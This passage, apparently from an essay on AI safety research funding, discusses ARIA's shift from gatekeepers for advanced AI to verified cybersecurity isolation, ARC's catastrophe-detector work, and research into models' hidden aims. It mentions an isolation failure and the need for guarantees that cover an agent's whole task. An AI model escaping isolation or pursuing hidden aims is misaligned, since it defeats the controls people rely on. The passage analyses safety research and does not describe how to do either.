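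Some evidence points to a drift towards measurable work, though each case has another explanation. ARIA's programme moved from gatekeepers for advanced AI to cybersecurity, and Ammann calls the verified artefacts it will produce there "the most measurable impacts within the programme's lifetime". But she and Dalrymple attribute the move to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of protecting critical systems, and the July incident suggests they were right about the urgency. ARC's public contest deals only with estimating averages efficiently, not with the risk that a catastrophe detector is wrong. ARC says it also has an approach to that risk, but that problem has no exact answer to score entries against.

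However, the measurable problems are often real. Verified isolation would address a failure that has already happened, while a research programme on hidden aims might produce nothing checkable for years. The worry is most justified where a field keeps improving a number after something else has become the main gap. For language models, a tighter bound on one 32-token response is now less useful than even a loose bound that covers an agent's whole task, including its tools. A funder could therefore ask applicants which answer in the table their work would change, and give less weight to proposals that only tighten a bound.
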